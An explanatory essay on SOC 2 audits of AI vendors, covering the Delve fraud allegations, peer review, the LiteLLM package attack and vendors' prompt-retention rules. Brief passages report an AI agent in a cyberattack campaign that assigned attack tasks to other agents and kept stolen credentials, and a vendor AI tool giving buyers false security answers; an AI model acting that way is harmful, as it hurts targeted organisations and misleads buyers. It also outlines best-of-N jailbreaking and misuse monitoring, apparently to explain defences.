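A buyer who doesn't ask for an audit report often sends the vendor a questionnaire instead. If it asks whether the vendor promptly closes the accounts of people who leave, the vendor will answer yes, probably in good faith. Northmere, the imaginary provider, would have answered yes too, but its auditor found the account that stayed open for 19 days.

Auditors also find such failures in real companies. COCPA's *From Findings to Fixes* (2026) introduces an article by the auditor Esteban Rosas on five control failures that often appear in SOC 2 reports. Mondaq's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting* summarises a 2024 study of SOC reports, some of which listed eight to ten exceptions, mostly under the same criterion or objective. A questionnaire would probably not produce such a list. But the auditors in those cases gave clean opinions, and the standards did not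 require them to explain why. A buyer who reads only the opinion therefore gets much less from a Type 2 report than its defenders have in mind.

### What companies change in order to pass

At a young software company, ten engineers may share one administrator password, and nobody may have decided whom to call if a customer's data leaks. To get through a first SOC 2 audit, the company normally has to give each engineer a separate account, start access reviews (regular checks of who can reach which systems), record what people do in those systems, and write an incident plan. These changes can protect prompts even if no customer reads the report. After an access review, the company may remove access for an engineer who no longer needs to read request logs, and a record of who opened which files helps it work out what a thief took.

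Linton says companies that care about security value a proper audit because, although they don't want the auditor to find problems, they treat any findings as a chance to improve. Rosas thinks most of the common failures are easy to correct. Neither gives figures on how much safer companies become.

A company can also produce the documents without changing much. Many now use compliance automation software, which collects evidence and drafts documents for the audit. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, says some cheap reports are identical except for the client's logo. An incident plan that came from a template and was never rehearsed may not help much.

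In *Fraudulent GRC Allegations* (2026), Adam Shnider, who runs the assessment business at the security firm Coalfire, argues that automation can improve an audit by pulling evidence straight from a company's cloud systems. The auditor still has to check that the software covered every relevant system, applied the right rules and used recent data. Shnider suggests that buyers ask the auditor how they validated the automation, and treat a vague answer, or one that comes from the software company, as a warning.

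### One audit for many customers

An AI vendor with 5,000 business customers could not let each of them inspect it. If every inspection took one person two days, the vendor would host about 40 inspectors every working day, and each would be another outsider near systems that hold other customers' prompts. With SOC 2, one audit firm examines the vendor and all the customers can read its report, so a small college that could never afford to audit a cloud company gets the same report as a bank.

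If the auditor missed something, or the vendor left a service out of the audit, all 5,000 customers lack the same evidence, and each may assume that a bigger customer has checked.

### What "reasonable assurance" means

A SOC 2 audit is an *examination*, which gives the highest level of assurance that accountants offer. In an examination, the accountant gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong opinion acceptably low. This is called reasonable assurance. In a *review*, the accountant does less, mainly asking questions and analysing figures, and reports only whether they found anything that needs correcting. This is called limited assurance. Under *agreed-upon procedures*, the accountant carries out a list of steps and reports the findings without an opinion.

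A SOC 2 report does not offer absolute assurance, as Linford & Co explains. Sampling has limits, and employees who work together can hide a failure from an auditor. Auditors also have to judge how much evidence is enough. *SOC Compliance Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026), from another audit firm, AAFCPAs, stresses that this judgement takes experience and that software can't supply it.

The standards don't quantify "acceptably low", but an invented example shows how much a careful audit could reduce a buyer's risk. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 vendors have a serious failure in the audited controls. Careful auditors catch 95 of them and give all 900 sound vendors clean opinions. A buyer who insists on a clean opinion then chooses from 905 vendors, 5 of which are unsound, so the risk of choosing an unsound vendor falls from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

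Now suppose that one audit in five passes every vendor. Of the 100 unsound vendors, 20 pass because they get one of these audits and 4 pass a careful one, so 24 of the 924 vendors that pass are unsound, or 2.6 per cent. If unsound vendors seek out lenient auditors and half of them find one, the figure rises to about 5.5 per cent. Even then, a clean opinion cuts the buyer's risk almost in half, which supports the defenders. But nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the bad audits, and a buyer who can't tell them from careful ones has to give every report less weight.

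Defenders also think critics expect more from SOC 2 than it was designed to provide. Jeff Brown, a faculty member at the security advisory firm IANS, says in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that a Type 2 report "was never meant to be a security guarantee". Thieves can break into a vendor whose controls worked as described, just as a company can go bankrupt after a clean financial audit through no fault of the auditor. The law firm Jackson Lewis, on its Workplace Privacy Report blog, partly blames buyers who take a report as proof that a vendor is secure right now.

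This is a fair account of what auditors promise, but vendors contribute to buyers' misunderstanding. They put the SOC 2 badge on their websites because it makes people feel safe, and few of them state the report's limits next to it. The argument also makes the value of SOC 2 hard to test, because a defender can explain away any single breach.

### Peer review and licensing

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a compliance automation platform, of supplying audit reports with conclusions written in advance. Delve denies this, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Defenders of SOC 2 answer that a fraudulent audit violates the standard, so it doesn't show that the standard is bad. Pawlicki said that a boilerplate report signed by someone who did no work has "zero value", and that most firms do the work properly. On this view, the remedy is for peer reviewers and state licensing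 boards to catch the firms that don't.

In a peer review, an accountant from an unconnected firm checks a firm's work. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) sets the interval at three years. The reviewer examines how the firm manages quality, reads a selection of its files, and gives it a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. Firms with a lower rating than pass must take corrective action, which can mean retraining staff or paying an outsider to check reports before the firm issues them. If a firm conceals its SOC 2 work from the reviewer, the AICPA can expel it from the programme and publish the expulsion.

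States can take away an accounting licence, which the AICPA can't do. Delaware requires peer review for a firm to renew its licence, according to the Delaware Division of Professional Regulation's *Peer Review Program Information*. Its board can also suspend a permit before a hearing if there is a clear and immediate danger to the public, according to Justia's *2025 Delaware Code* (2025). Boards sometimes use their powers. The Alabama State Board of Public Accountancy's *Board Actions as of 7/10/2026* (2026) lists an accountant who lost his licence in 2007 for not completing peer review.

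The New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026) for May includes a draft annual report that counts 214 reviews in 2025 of firms that perform audits or similar work. Of these, 168 ended in a pass, 20 in a pass with deficiencies and 26 in a fail. The state's oversight committee made 31 referrals to the office that disciplines professionals. Reviewers are clearly willing to fail firms, which supports the defenders' faith in the reviewers, but the figures cover all kinds of audit work and do not separate out SOC 2.

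### Enforcement in 2026

In 2026 the AICPA focused peer review more closely on SOC 2. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a reviewer who reads a single SOC 2 file often can't tell whether the firm copied it from another client's. So in May the AICPA told reviewers to ask how a firm uses automation platforms and whether it finishes audits implausibly fast. The AICPA's May *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also treats the hours a firm spends on SOC 2 audits as a risk factor. If something looks wrong, the reviewer may pull about five SOC 2 files from different partners and compare them. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact lead reviewers before they reviewed firms with SOC 2 clients, and specialists re-check some of the reviewers' conclusions.

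Five files can be enough to expose a firm that copies most of its reports. If half of a firm's reports are boilerplate, a reviewer who picks five at random has an 81 per cent chance of getting at least two boilerplate reports to compare. If only one report in ten is boilerplate, the chance is about 8 per cent. Reviews are also three years apart, so a firm that signs 1,000 reports a year could issue 3,000 between reviews. Some platforms hint in their marketing at thousands a year.

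The AICPA is trying to get information sooner. Firms in the programme must now complete an annual questionnaire about their practice, according to Illinois CPA Society's *2026 Forum* (2026). The AICPA also published ethics guidance in April on deals between auditors and platforms. Pawlicki told the Journal of Accountancy that a contract threatens an auditor's independence if it limits the auditor's power to set the scope and timing of the audit, obtain evidence or report problems. The AICPA may also create a SOC Quality Center, whose members could display their own badge.

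Peer review depends on having enough reviewers. According to the AICPA's draft strategy for peer review, reproduced in the New York State Education Department's August *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026), nearly half of the reviewers who do the most work are over 60, and many plan to retire within five years. Peer review also misses firms that never enrol and people who sign as accountants without a licence. Pawlicki says they are breaking state law, so dealing with them falls to the state boards. Jeff Cook, a principal at the audit firm Fortreum, wants people to tell those boards about firms that ignore the standards.

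In March 2026 Linford & Co sent an open letter to at least one state board, New York's, complaining about "audit mills" that compete on price and speed and platforms that bundle their software with an audit. The firm still considers SOC 2 one of the most accessible ways to demonstrate trust, provided the auditor is good, but it wants boards to revoke the licences of auditors who ignore the independence rules. The letter is partly an advertisement, since it ends with a pitch to prospective clients, but the firm also takes a risk by describing the market this way because it depends on SOC 2's reputation. New York's oversight committee reviewed the letter in May, and the minutes record no action.

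No state board appears to have issued a public order in 2026 disciplining anyone over a SOC 2 audit. Investigations are slow and often confidential, so some may be under way. So far, an auditor tempted to sign without testing has seen new guidance and closer peer review, but has not seen a colleague publicly lose a licence for doing so.

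## The case that a SOC 2 report assures little

Critics of SOC 2 make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that some reports are false because the auditor signed without doing the tests. The second is that even an honest report may omit what an AI customer most wants to know, such as whether the vendor deletes prompts on time. If state boards revoked every dishonest auditor's licence, there would be far fewer false reports, but a security-only report still wouldn't have to cover deletion.

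In *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, Chio (2026) argues that buyers should have been asking whether a vendor does what its SOC 2 report claims, instead of whether it has a report. Clarence Chio runs Coverbase, a vendor-risk company, so he gains if buyers agree. His question is better, but it is enough only if the report covers the right things. A vendor could do everything in its report and still keep prompts for years.

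### Why careful auditors can lose business

The vendor picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides what the audit covers, but its customers rely on the result, and many never look at it. In *Delve*, a long attack on the compliance automation platform of that name, the anonymous former customer DeepDelver (2026) recalls that quite a few large companies ticked a box without opening the SOC 2 report.

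If buyers check only whether a vendor has a SOC 2 report, a careful auditor is at a disadvantage. In an invented example, proper testing takes 120 hours and costs an audit firm $18,000, while a firm that skips most of the testing spends 8 hours and $1,200. The second firm can charge $5,000 and make a good profit, but the careful firm would lose $13,000 at that price. A vendor that pays the careful firm's full price gets the same credential and probably no extra sales. Over time, the careful firm has to cut its hours or find other work.

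The economist George Akerlof described a similar process in the used-car market in 1970. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. The market for SOC 2 reports has an additional problem because a vendor that buys a bad audit, unlike the buyer of a bad car, passes most of the risk to its customers.

Some prices in this market are very low. DeepDelver says Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped to $6,000 when it heard about a competitor, and offered to include ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the entire $6,000 went to the penetration test, the tester would earn only $30 an hour. According to DeepDelver, the company received an automated scan instead of the test.

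Platforms that recommend auditors create another pressure against reporting failures. An auditor with 100 unconnected clients can report a serious failure at one, lose that client, and keep the other 99. If a single platform supplied all 100, the auditor may worry about losing them all. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* tells auditors to look closely at contract terms that make them financially dependent on a platform. KPMG, drawing on that article, names undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to independence in these arrangements.

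Accountants were warning about this before anyone accused Delve in public. On 1 February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy reported that accountants who perform these audits thought promises of faster and cheaper reports put the credibility of SOC reports at risk. The warning came from a feature in the AICPA's magazine that quoted the chair of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, though critics sometimes credit it to an AICPA committee. The AICPA has since given the warning a more official role. According to the Journal, its staff planned to send the article to the leaders of peer reviews from June.

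Defenders can reply that a low price doesn't prove a bad audit. Accounting Today's *SOC 2 reports reimagined* predicts that SOC 2 audits will keep getting easier, faster and cheaper, and argues that auditors who shun the new tools miss a chance to offer something more valuable than paperwork. If software collects in an hour what used to take a junior accountant a week, the fee should fall. This is a good reply when the hours saved are clerical, but a buyer can't tell from the fee whether they were.

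Vendors also have some reason to avoid a bad audit, because they can lose sales if buyers stop trusting the report. DeepDelver's company lost several deals when stricter buyers asked for its penetration test and risk assessment. But these buyers found the problem by asking for documents other than the SOC 2 report, which had not revealed it.

Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial statements, so this arrangement can't by itself make a report worthless. But in financial auditing, a US regulator, the PCAOB, inspects the auditors of listed companies. Blake Oliver, a CPA, recalls in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the PCAOB found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 BF Borgers audits it inspected. Even so, the firm faced minimal consequences for years, until the Securities and Exchange Commission charged it with fabricating audit documentation affecting more than 1,500 filings.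 Oliver asks who is checking the SOC 2 reports of private companies. Peer reviewers check them, but only every three years.

### The accusations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. It went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, reached a valuation of $300 million, and had more than 1,700 customers by March 2026, according to Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*.

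In late December 2025, somebody emailed a few hundred of those customers, saying that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik told customers that human error had exposed the spreadsheet, that the reports in it were drafts, and that their own reports were still valid. DeepDelver, whose employer had received the email, then investigated with people from other Delve customers and published the results on 19 March 2026.

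The post's best-known claim concerns 494 SOC 2 reports from the leak. DeepDelver searched them for particular sentences from the standard system description and found one in 493 reports and another, which has a grammatical mistake, in 492. News articles often describe the 493 reports as nearly identical, but this search showed only that they share sentences. That is fairly weak evidence of fraud, since many companies could start from the same template and then have a real audit.

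The test results are harder to explain innocently. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type 2, and DeepDelver says all 259 had the same results, with the same word missing. In every one, the auditor supposedly couldn't test whether the company deletes customers' data when they leave, because no customer had left during the period. If each company had a 90 per cent chance of keeping all its customers for three months, independently of the others, the probability that all 259 did so would be 0.9²⁵⁹, or about one in 700 billion. Even if each company's chance were 99 per cent, the probability would be only about 7 per cent.

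This was also the control closest to the deletion of stored prompts. A university with one of these reports would have had no evidence that the vendor deletes anything, even if everything in the report was true.

But the leaked reports were drafts, and an auditor might replace placeholder results after doing the tests. Whether auditors did so is the main factual dispute between the two sides. Delve says customers edit a draft, then licensed auditors independently test the controls and issue the final report. DeepDelver replies that the final reports didn't change. The post compares the draft and final reports for a company called Ziina and finds only one difference, a digital signature from the audit firm Accorp. DeepDelver says the same is true of every other company in the spreadsheet, but confirming that would require all of the final reports.

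Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusion before the customer had described its system, when no auditor could honestly have reached one. If Delve's account is right, the auditors must have formed their own conclusions later, and their working papers should show it. Those papers would settle much of the dispute, but they are not public.

DeepDelver also alleges that in the previous six months more than 99 per cent of Delve's clients used either Accorp, for SOC 2, or Gradient, for ISO 27001. The post describes both as Indian firms with US addresses but no real offices there. Where the staff work matters less than whether a licensed accountant supervised the tests. One draft is more telling, because it had the cover of another audit firm, Accorian, but Accorp's licence number inside. This may have been a clerical error, but it would be an odd one if each firm wrote its own reports.

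Delve denied the accusations on 20 March. In early April it apologised for the inconvenience to customers, and Kaushik conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard, but he did not concede fraud.

| Accusation | Delve's reply | Change Delve later announced |
|---|---|---|
| Delve writes the audit reports, including the auditor's conclusions | Auditors issue the final reports, and Delve uses templates that they provide | Stopped all automation that interacts with audit work |
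| Delve supplies fake evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened | These are templates, which customers must review and edit | Clearer notices that templates are only starting points |
| The audit firms sign whatever Delve gives them | The firms are independent and established, and customers can choose their own | Removed firms that did not meet its standards, and offered free re-audits |

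The changes suggest that Delve found something wrong with its auditors and its automation, but a company might also make them to calm its customers. Kaushik says the evidence came from an attacker who bought Delve's product under false pretences and stole the data. That could matter in court and may be relevant to DeepDelver's motives, but it doesn't make the reports less genuine. Kaushik's own account supports their authenticity, because he describes the stolen file as Delve's audit tracking spreadsheet.

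In its post, DeepDelver admits that it adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. It also kept quiet when Delve's AI tool answered buyers' questionnaires with false claims based on those policies. People rarely invent embarrassing stories about themselves, so the admission makes the account somewhat more believable. Buyers who relied on questionnaires instead of SOC 2 reports would also have been misled.

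The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways", and UDLAP cites a TechCrunch story of 4 April with the same phrase in its headline. An accelerator may drop a company for many reasons, so the removal does not establish that the accusations are true. No court, licensing board or other authority appears to have made a public finding for or against Delve by early December 2026.

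False reports also don't show that the companies they cover were insecure. Scape, a Delve customer, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls exist and operate independently of Delve. That may well be right, but if nobody tested those controls, Scape's customers have only its word for them, as they would with no audit at all.

Defenders of SOC 2 can fairly point out that all 494 reports came from one platform and so can't show how common false reports are elsewhere. There is no public register of SOC 2 reports to sample from. Because the reports are confidential, copying is also hard to spot. A buyer who reads one boilerplate report may find nothing strange in it, and DeepDelver saw the pattern only because hundreds leaked together.

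Careful reading can still catch some problems. Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company, had written its own, much more detailed description, and its SOC 2 report was the only one without the standard sentence. According to DeepDelver, the description claimed the audit covered all five categories, including confidentiality and privacy, but the tests in the same report covered only security. A buyer could have found this by comparing the description with the tests.

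### What the LiteLLM attack adds

Many people connected the Delve affair with an attack on LiteLLM, software that companies can use to run their own gateway to more than 100 AI models. On 24 March 2026, five days after DeepDelver's post, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python packages. They were available for about 40 minutes, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The malware searched any computer that installed it for passwords and keys, including cloud and database credentials.

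TechInformed cites about 3.5 million downloads of LiteLLM in one day at the end of March. That rate gives about 97,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many of them would be of older, safe versions.

LiteLLM's link to Delve is real but limited. TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certifications, and Digital Today, citing TechCrunch, says LiteLLM had hired Delve twice for that work. On 30 March LiteLLM announced that it would repeat its SOC 2 Type 2 audit and ISO 27001 certification with Vanta, a rival of Delve, and look for independent auditors. Dholakia's announcement, *LiteLLM + Vanta*, doesn't mention Delve. LiteLLM has since finished the process, according to its *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

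None of this shows that a bad audit caused the attack. LiteLLM used a security scanner called Trivy when it built new releases, and the attackers got in through Trivy after somebody tampered with it on 19 March. LiteLLM said the damage was worse because it ran different jobs in one shared environment, kept long-lived release passwords there, and didn't pin Trivy to a known version. It says in its *Security Update* (2026) that its new release system has isolated environments and stronger security checks.

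A careful auditor might have questioned the release passwords, since the security criteria cover access to systems. The auditor might not have checked the Trivy setting, because companies write their own controls and LiteLLM may not have had one for it. SOC 2 reports usually cover hosted services, and LiteLLM said its hosted cloud service was unaffected, so the package that spread the malware may have been outside the audit. The attack is therefore poor evidence that false reports lead to breaches, but it does suggest that an honest report can miss the part of a company that fails.

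People whose data leaked from Mercor, a company that hires gig workers to train AI, sued it after a breach connected with the LiteLLM attack. One suit also names Delve and the company behind LiteLLM as defendants, according to a Business Insider article reposted by Corrmag. The complaint cites the "whistleblower" at Delve, so it repeats DeepDelver's accusations and doesn't independently confirm them. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists another suit, a class action filed in California on 1 April, that names only Mercor.

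### What an honest AI audit can leave out

The gap for AI services would remain even if every auditor were careful. Aldis and Brook are imaginary companies that sell the same kind of AI writing assistant. Both have Type 2 reports with clean opinions and no exceptions, and both send prompts to an outside model provider whose controls the audits don't cover. Aldis chose to include only its web application in its audit, under the security category. Brook chose to include its debugging logs as well, under the security, confidentiality and privacy categories.

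| What a customer wants to know | What Aldis's auditor tested | What Brook's auditor tested |
|---|---|---|
| Which staff can read prompts? | Access to the chat history | Access to the chat history and the logs |
| Does the vendor delete prompts on time? | Nothing | Deletion from the chat history and the logs |
| Does the vendor train models on prompts? | Nothing | Uses of personal information only |
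| Does the model provider keep a copy? | Whether Aldis reviews the provider's security | Also whether the provider has promised confidentiality |

Both vendors can display the same badge, and a buyer who asks only whether a report exists can't tell them apart. Brook probably paid more for its audit and took a greater risk of exceptions, because its auditor had more to test. If buyers don't reward Brook for the broader audit, vendors have a reason to keep their audits narrow, even if everyone involved is honest.

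The AICPA's publications largely support the critics. The current SOC 2 criteria contain nothing specific to prompt logs, training on customers' prompts or model providers. In July 2025 the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart were still urging accountants to help develop criteria for AI assurance, according to NYSSCPA's *CPA Canada AICPA report highlights importance of closing the AI trust gap* (2025). The AICPA has since addressed AI in a proposed update of the SOC 2 criteria, which its *Audit & Assurance* page dates to 28 October 2026, but the draft leaves out prompt retention.

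Defenders answer that the criteria are general on purpose. A rule about "confidential information" covers prompts and whatever replaces them, while a rule about chat logs might have missed agent traces. The AICPA can also add guidance without rewriting the criteria, as it did in 2022 for newer technological threats (EY, 2022). Auditors who want to examine AI can already do so. KPMG lists several places where AI may matter in a SOC examination, including the system description, the risk assessment, the company's commitments to customers and the competence of the audit team.

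This is a good answer to the claim that SOC 2 can't cover stored prompts. The critics' better point is that SOC 2 doesn't require vendors to include them, and a customer learns what the vendor left out only by reading the report. Customers with enough leverage can ask for more, and an auditor can add outside criteria in what accountants call a SOC 2+ examination. A small college acting alone is unlikely to get this from a large AI vendor.

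A separate certificate might fill part of the gap. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires an accredited auditor to review production code, configuration and logs, and then tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that sells the service. The test is much more technical than most SOC 2 audits, and the standard changes every quarter to keep up with AI. But adversarial prompts show how an agent behaves under attack, so an agent could resist all of them even if its vendor kept a copy of each customer's prompts for years.

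## Whether vendors should keep prompts at all

An auditor can test whether a vendor deletes prompts after 30 days, but not whether it should keep them that long. Vendors and customers disagree about how long to keep prompts, more sharply since June 2026, when Anthropic stopped offering ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models. Anthropic wanted to catch people who use those models for attacks, while many customers wanted it to hold nothing that a thief could steal or a court could demand. By the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had each built a system in which the customer stores the prompts and the vendor's software checks them for misuse.

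### Misuse that no single request reveals

A vendor that stores nothing has to judge each request on its own. This works if the request is plainly dangerous. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters a harder example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then in a later one asks about remote access or which security tools can detect an intruder. Either question alone could come from an ordinary system administrator.

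A hypothetical example shows how much a vendor gains by connecting such questions. Suppose attackers control ten of its million accounts. In any month, one in a hundred ordinary accounts asks about software weaknesses, one in a hundred about remote access, and one in a hundred about detection tools. If the vendor flags every account that asks about remote access, it flags about 10,000 innocent accounts along with the attackers' ten. If ordinary users ask the three questions independently, only about one innocent account will ask all of them, so a vendor that can connect the questions flags about eleven accounts, ten of which belong to attackers.

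In practice the questions are related, because security staff ask all three as part of their jobs. If 1,000 of the accounts belong to security staff, attackers make up only about 1 per cent of the list. Somebody then has to tell the attackers from the security staff, usually by reading the prompts, so a vendor that keeps prompts for this purpose will probably want people to be able to read some of them.

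Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If the vendor's filter has a 0.5 per cent chance of missing each variation, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attacks have also spread over many requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

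Monitoring can also protect the customer. A thief who steals a laboratory's API key can send requests that individually look like a researcher's. The vendor can notice the theft only by comparing those requests with what the laboratory normally sends. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen customer credentials.

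But a vendor doesn't always need the text of old prompts to connect requests. To catch best-of-N jailbreaking, it could count the requests the filter has blocked from each account. To catch Houze's attacker, it could store a label such as "asked about remote access" and delete the question. The strongest objection is that a vendor can only label what it already knows to look for. If it learns of a new kind of attack on the 20th of the month, it can search earlier prompts for victims only if it kept the text. A reviewer can also learn very little from labels about whether an account belongs to an attacker or a security team.

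Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said in its announcement how many attacks it caught only by looking across requests, so it is hard to judge how much this matters. Attackers can also adapt by spreading their work over more than 30 days, or by downloading a model and running it themselves, where no vendor is watching. So the case for keeping prompts is strongest for models that can do things freely available ones can't.

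### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies only to such models, which Anthropic calls "covered". Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts and replies stay in storage for 30 days on every platform where Anthropic offers the models, including other companies' clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos with extra safeguards, mainly against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anyone can buy Fable, but only approved partners can use Mythos.

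The rule required organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) to turn on retention to use the new models. It changed nothing for customers whose prompts Anthropic already kept.

The stated threats are jailbreaking by repetition, espionage by governments, and data extortion, in which criminals steal an organisation's files and demand money for them. Automated systems check the stored material, and Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read it. If the systems flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic automatically deletes the material after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept. Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years.

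These are sensible limits on employees who might look at the material out of curiosity. Customers can't see the log of reviewers or check the deletions, but an auditor could test both if Anthropic included them in a SOC 2 audit. The limits offer less protection against a court order, which can require Anthropic to keep the material and hand it over.

Anthropic expected to lose business over the rule. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it predicted that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule and saw a risk to the company if competitors did not follow. A company that only wanted more data would probably not target the customers most likely to leave over it. This is some evidence that the safety reason is sincere, but not that the monitoring works.

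### The case for keeping nothing

The simplest argument against retention is that nobody can steal a prompt that no longer exists. A laboratory that had ZDR and moved to Fable 5 went from almost no stored prompts to a month of them, and anyone who copied the store would get them all. A store holding a month of prompts from every customer of one of the most capable models is also a very attractive target.

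Some customers can't accept even a small risk. The ARC Prize Foundation tests AI models on puzzles that it keeps private, because a developer who saw the questions could train a model on them. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Protecting the stored prompts from outsiders would not have solved the foundation's problem, which was that the developer itself would keep them.

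A vendor that stores prompts may also be tempted to find new uses for them, such as training. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. A vendor that stores no prompts doesn't need to make that promise, because neither it nor its successors could later train on them.

Retention also adds settings that customers can get wrong. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched on Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to many companies' models, customers had to switch their accounts to a mode called "provider data share" to use them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said in its documentation that customers who chose this mode were instructing it to keep data and share it with the model's developer. The security firm Securosis objected that customers had used Bedrock as a neutral broker and were now sending prompts through it to Anthropic, where people might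 review them.

InfoQ (2026) reports that three days later, on 12 June, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive. Customers who had turned on sharing for the whole account lost the models but still had the setting on. InfoQ advised them to adopt a rule, documented by a specialist named Farris, that blocks every retention mode except "none" across an organisation, with exceptions for approved accounts. Fable 5 has since come back to Bedrock, and Anthropic now says that data retained there stays in AWS. A customer who hasn't checked the terms since June would therefore be wrong about who holds its prompts.

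### The New York Times preservation order

The clearest example of a vendor keeping data past its usual retention period comes from a court case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they infringed its copyright by training models on its articles. The newspaper and other news publishers wanted to examine what ChatGPT wrote for users, and complained that OpenAI was deleting possible evidence. OpenAI normally removed a chat from its systems within 30 days of a user deleting it.

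On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, until further notice from the court. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its promises to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June.

OpenAI explained in a public statement that month which customers the order affected:

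| Affected | Not affected |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | ChatGPT Enterprise |
| ChatGPT Team, a plan for small businesses | ChatGPT Edu, the plan for universities |
| API customers without ZDR | API customers using ZDR |

The court's preservation order did not affect customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. It did not affect universities with ChatGPT Edu either, but only because the court excluded that product. If a laboratory at one of those universities used the ordinary API for its own software, OpenAI had to keep the laboratory's logs past the 30 days in its terms. OpenAI said it stored the preserved data separately and that only a small legal and security team could reach it.

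OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the two sides that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing details that identified the users. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample came from consumer accounts, not from business or API customers, and the conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024. They were older than the preservation order, and OpenAI had them because it keeps chat history until a user deletes it, so the publishers did not get 20 million chats that users had tried to erase. The order shows that a court can make a vendor hand over years of conversations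 if the vendor has kept them.

Defenders of retention can fairly say that the court supervised all of this, unlike a theft, and that lawsuits sometimes need evidence a company would rather delete. But the users were not parties to the case, and many had probably never considered that a dispute between a newspaper and a software company could affect their chats.

### Letting the customer hold the prompts

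Anthropic's rule assumed that whoever looks for misuse must also store the prompts. In August 2026 OpenAI proposed to separate the two jobs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP). With ZDR, it works roughly like this:

1. The customer sends a request, and OpenAI's existing filters check it on its own.
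2. The prompt and reply go into storage that the customer controls.
3. OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests together and look for patterns of misuse.
4. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides from that signal whether to act against the account. The customer can look into the matter in its own records, and may choose to show OpenAI some of them in order to appeal.

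OpenAI also planned a version in which it stores the prompts itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Its staff would have no copy of the keys.

By late November, PSP had moved beyond the preview, and OpenAI's API terms listed it as an option for customers who set up their own storage and meet some technical requirements. The terms also describe "Private Retention", which uses OpenAI's storage. OpenAI can impose this on customers that already have ZDR, for particular models, with written notice. It then keeps the content in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it. The August post had said staff could not read such content at all. The exception may refer only to images of suspected child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps and reviews under every arrangement, but a customer should ask who could decrypt anything else.

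OpenAI also has a stricter emergency measure, called Safety Retention, which lets it withdraw ZDR for a customer's use of particular models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It again gives written notice, and people can then review whatever its systems flag. OpenAI therefore reserved the right to withdraw ZDR, even though it presented itself in August as the company that would keep offering it.

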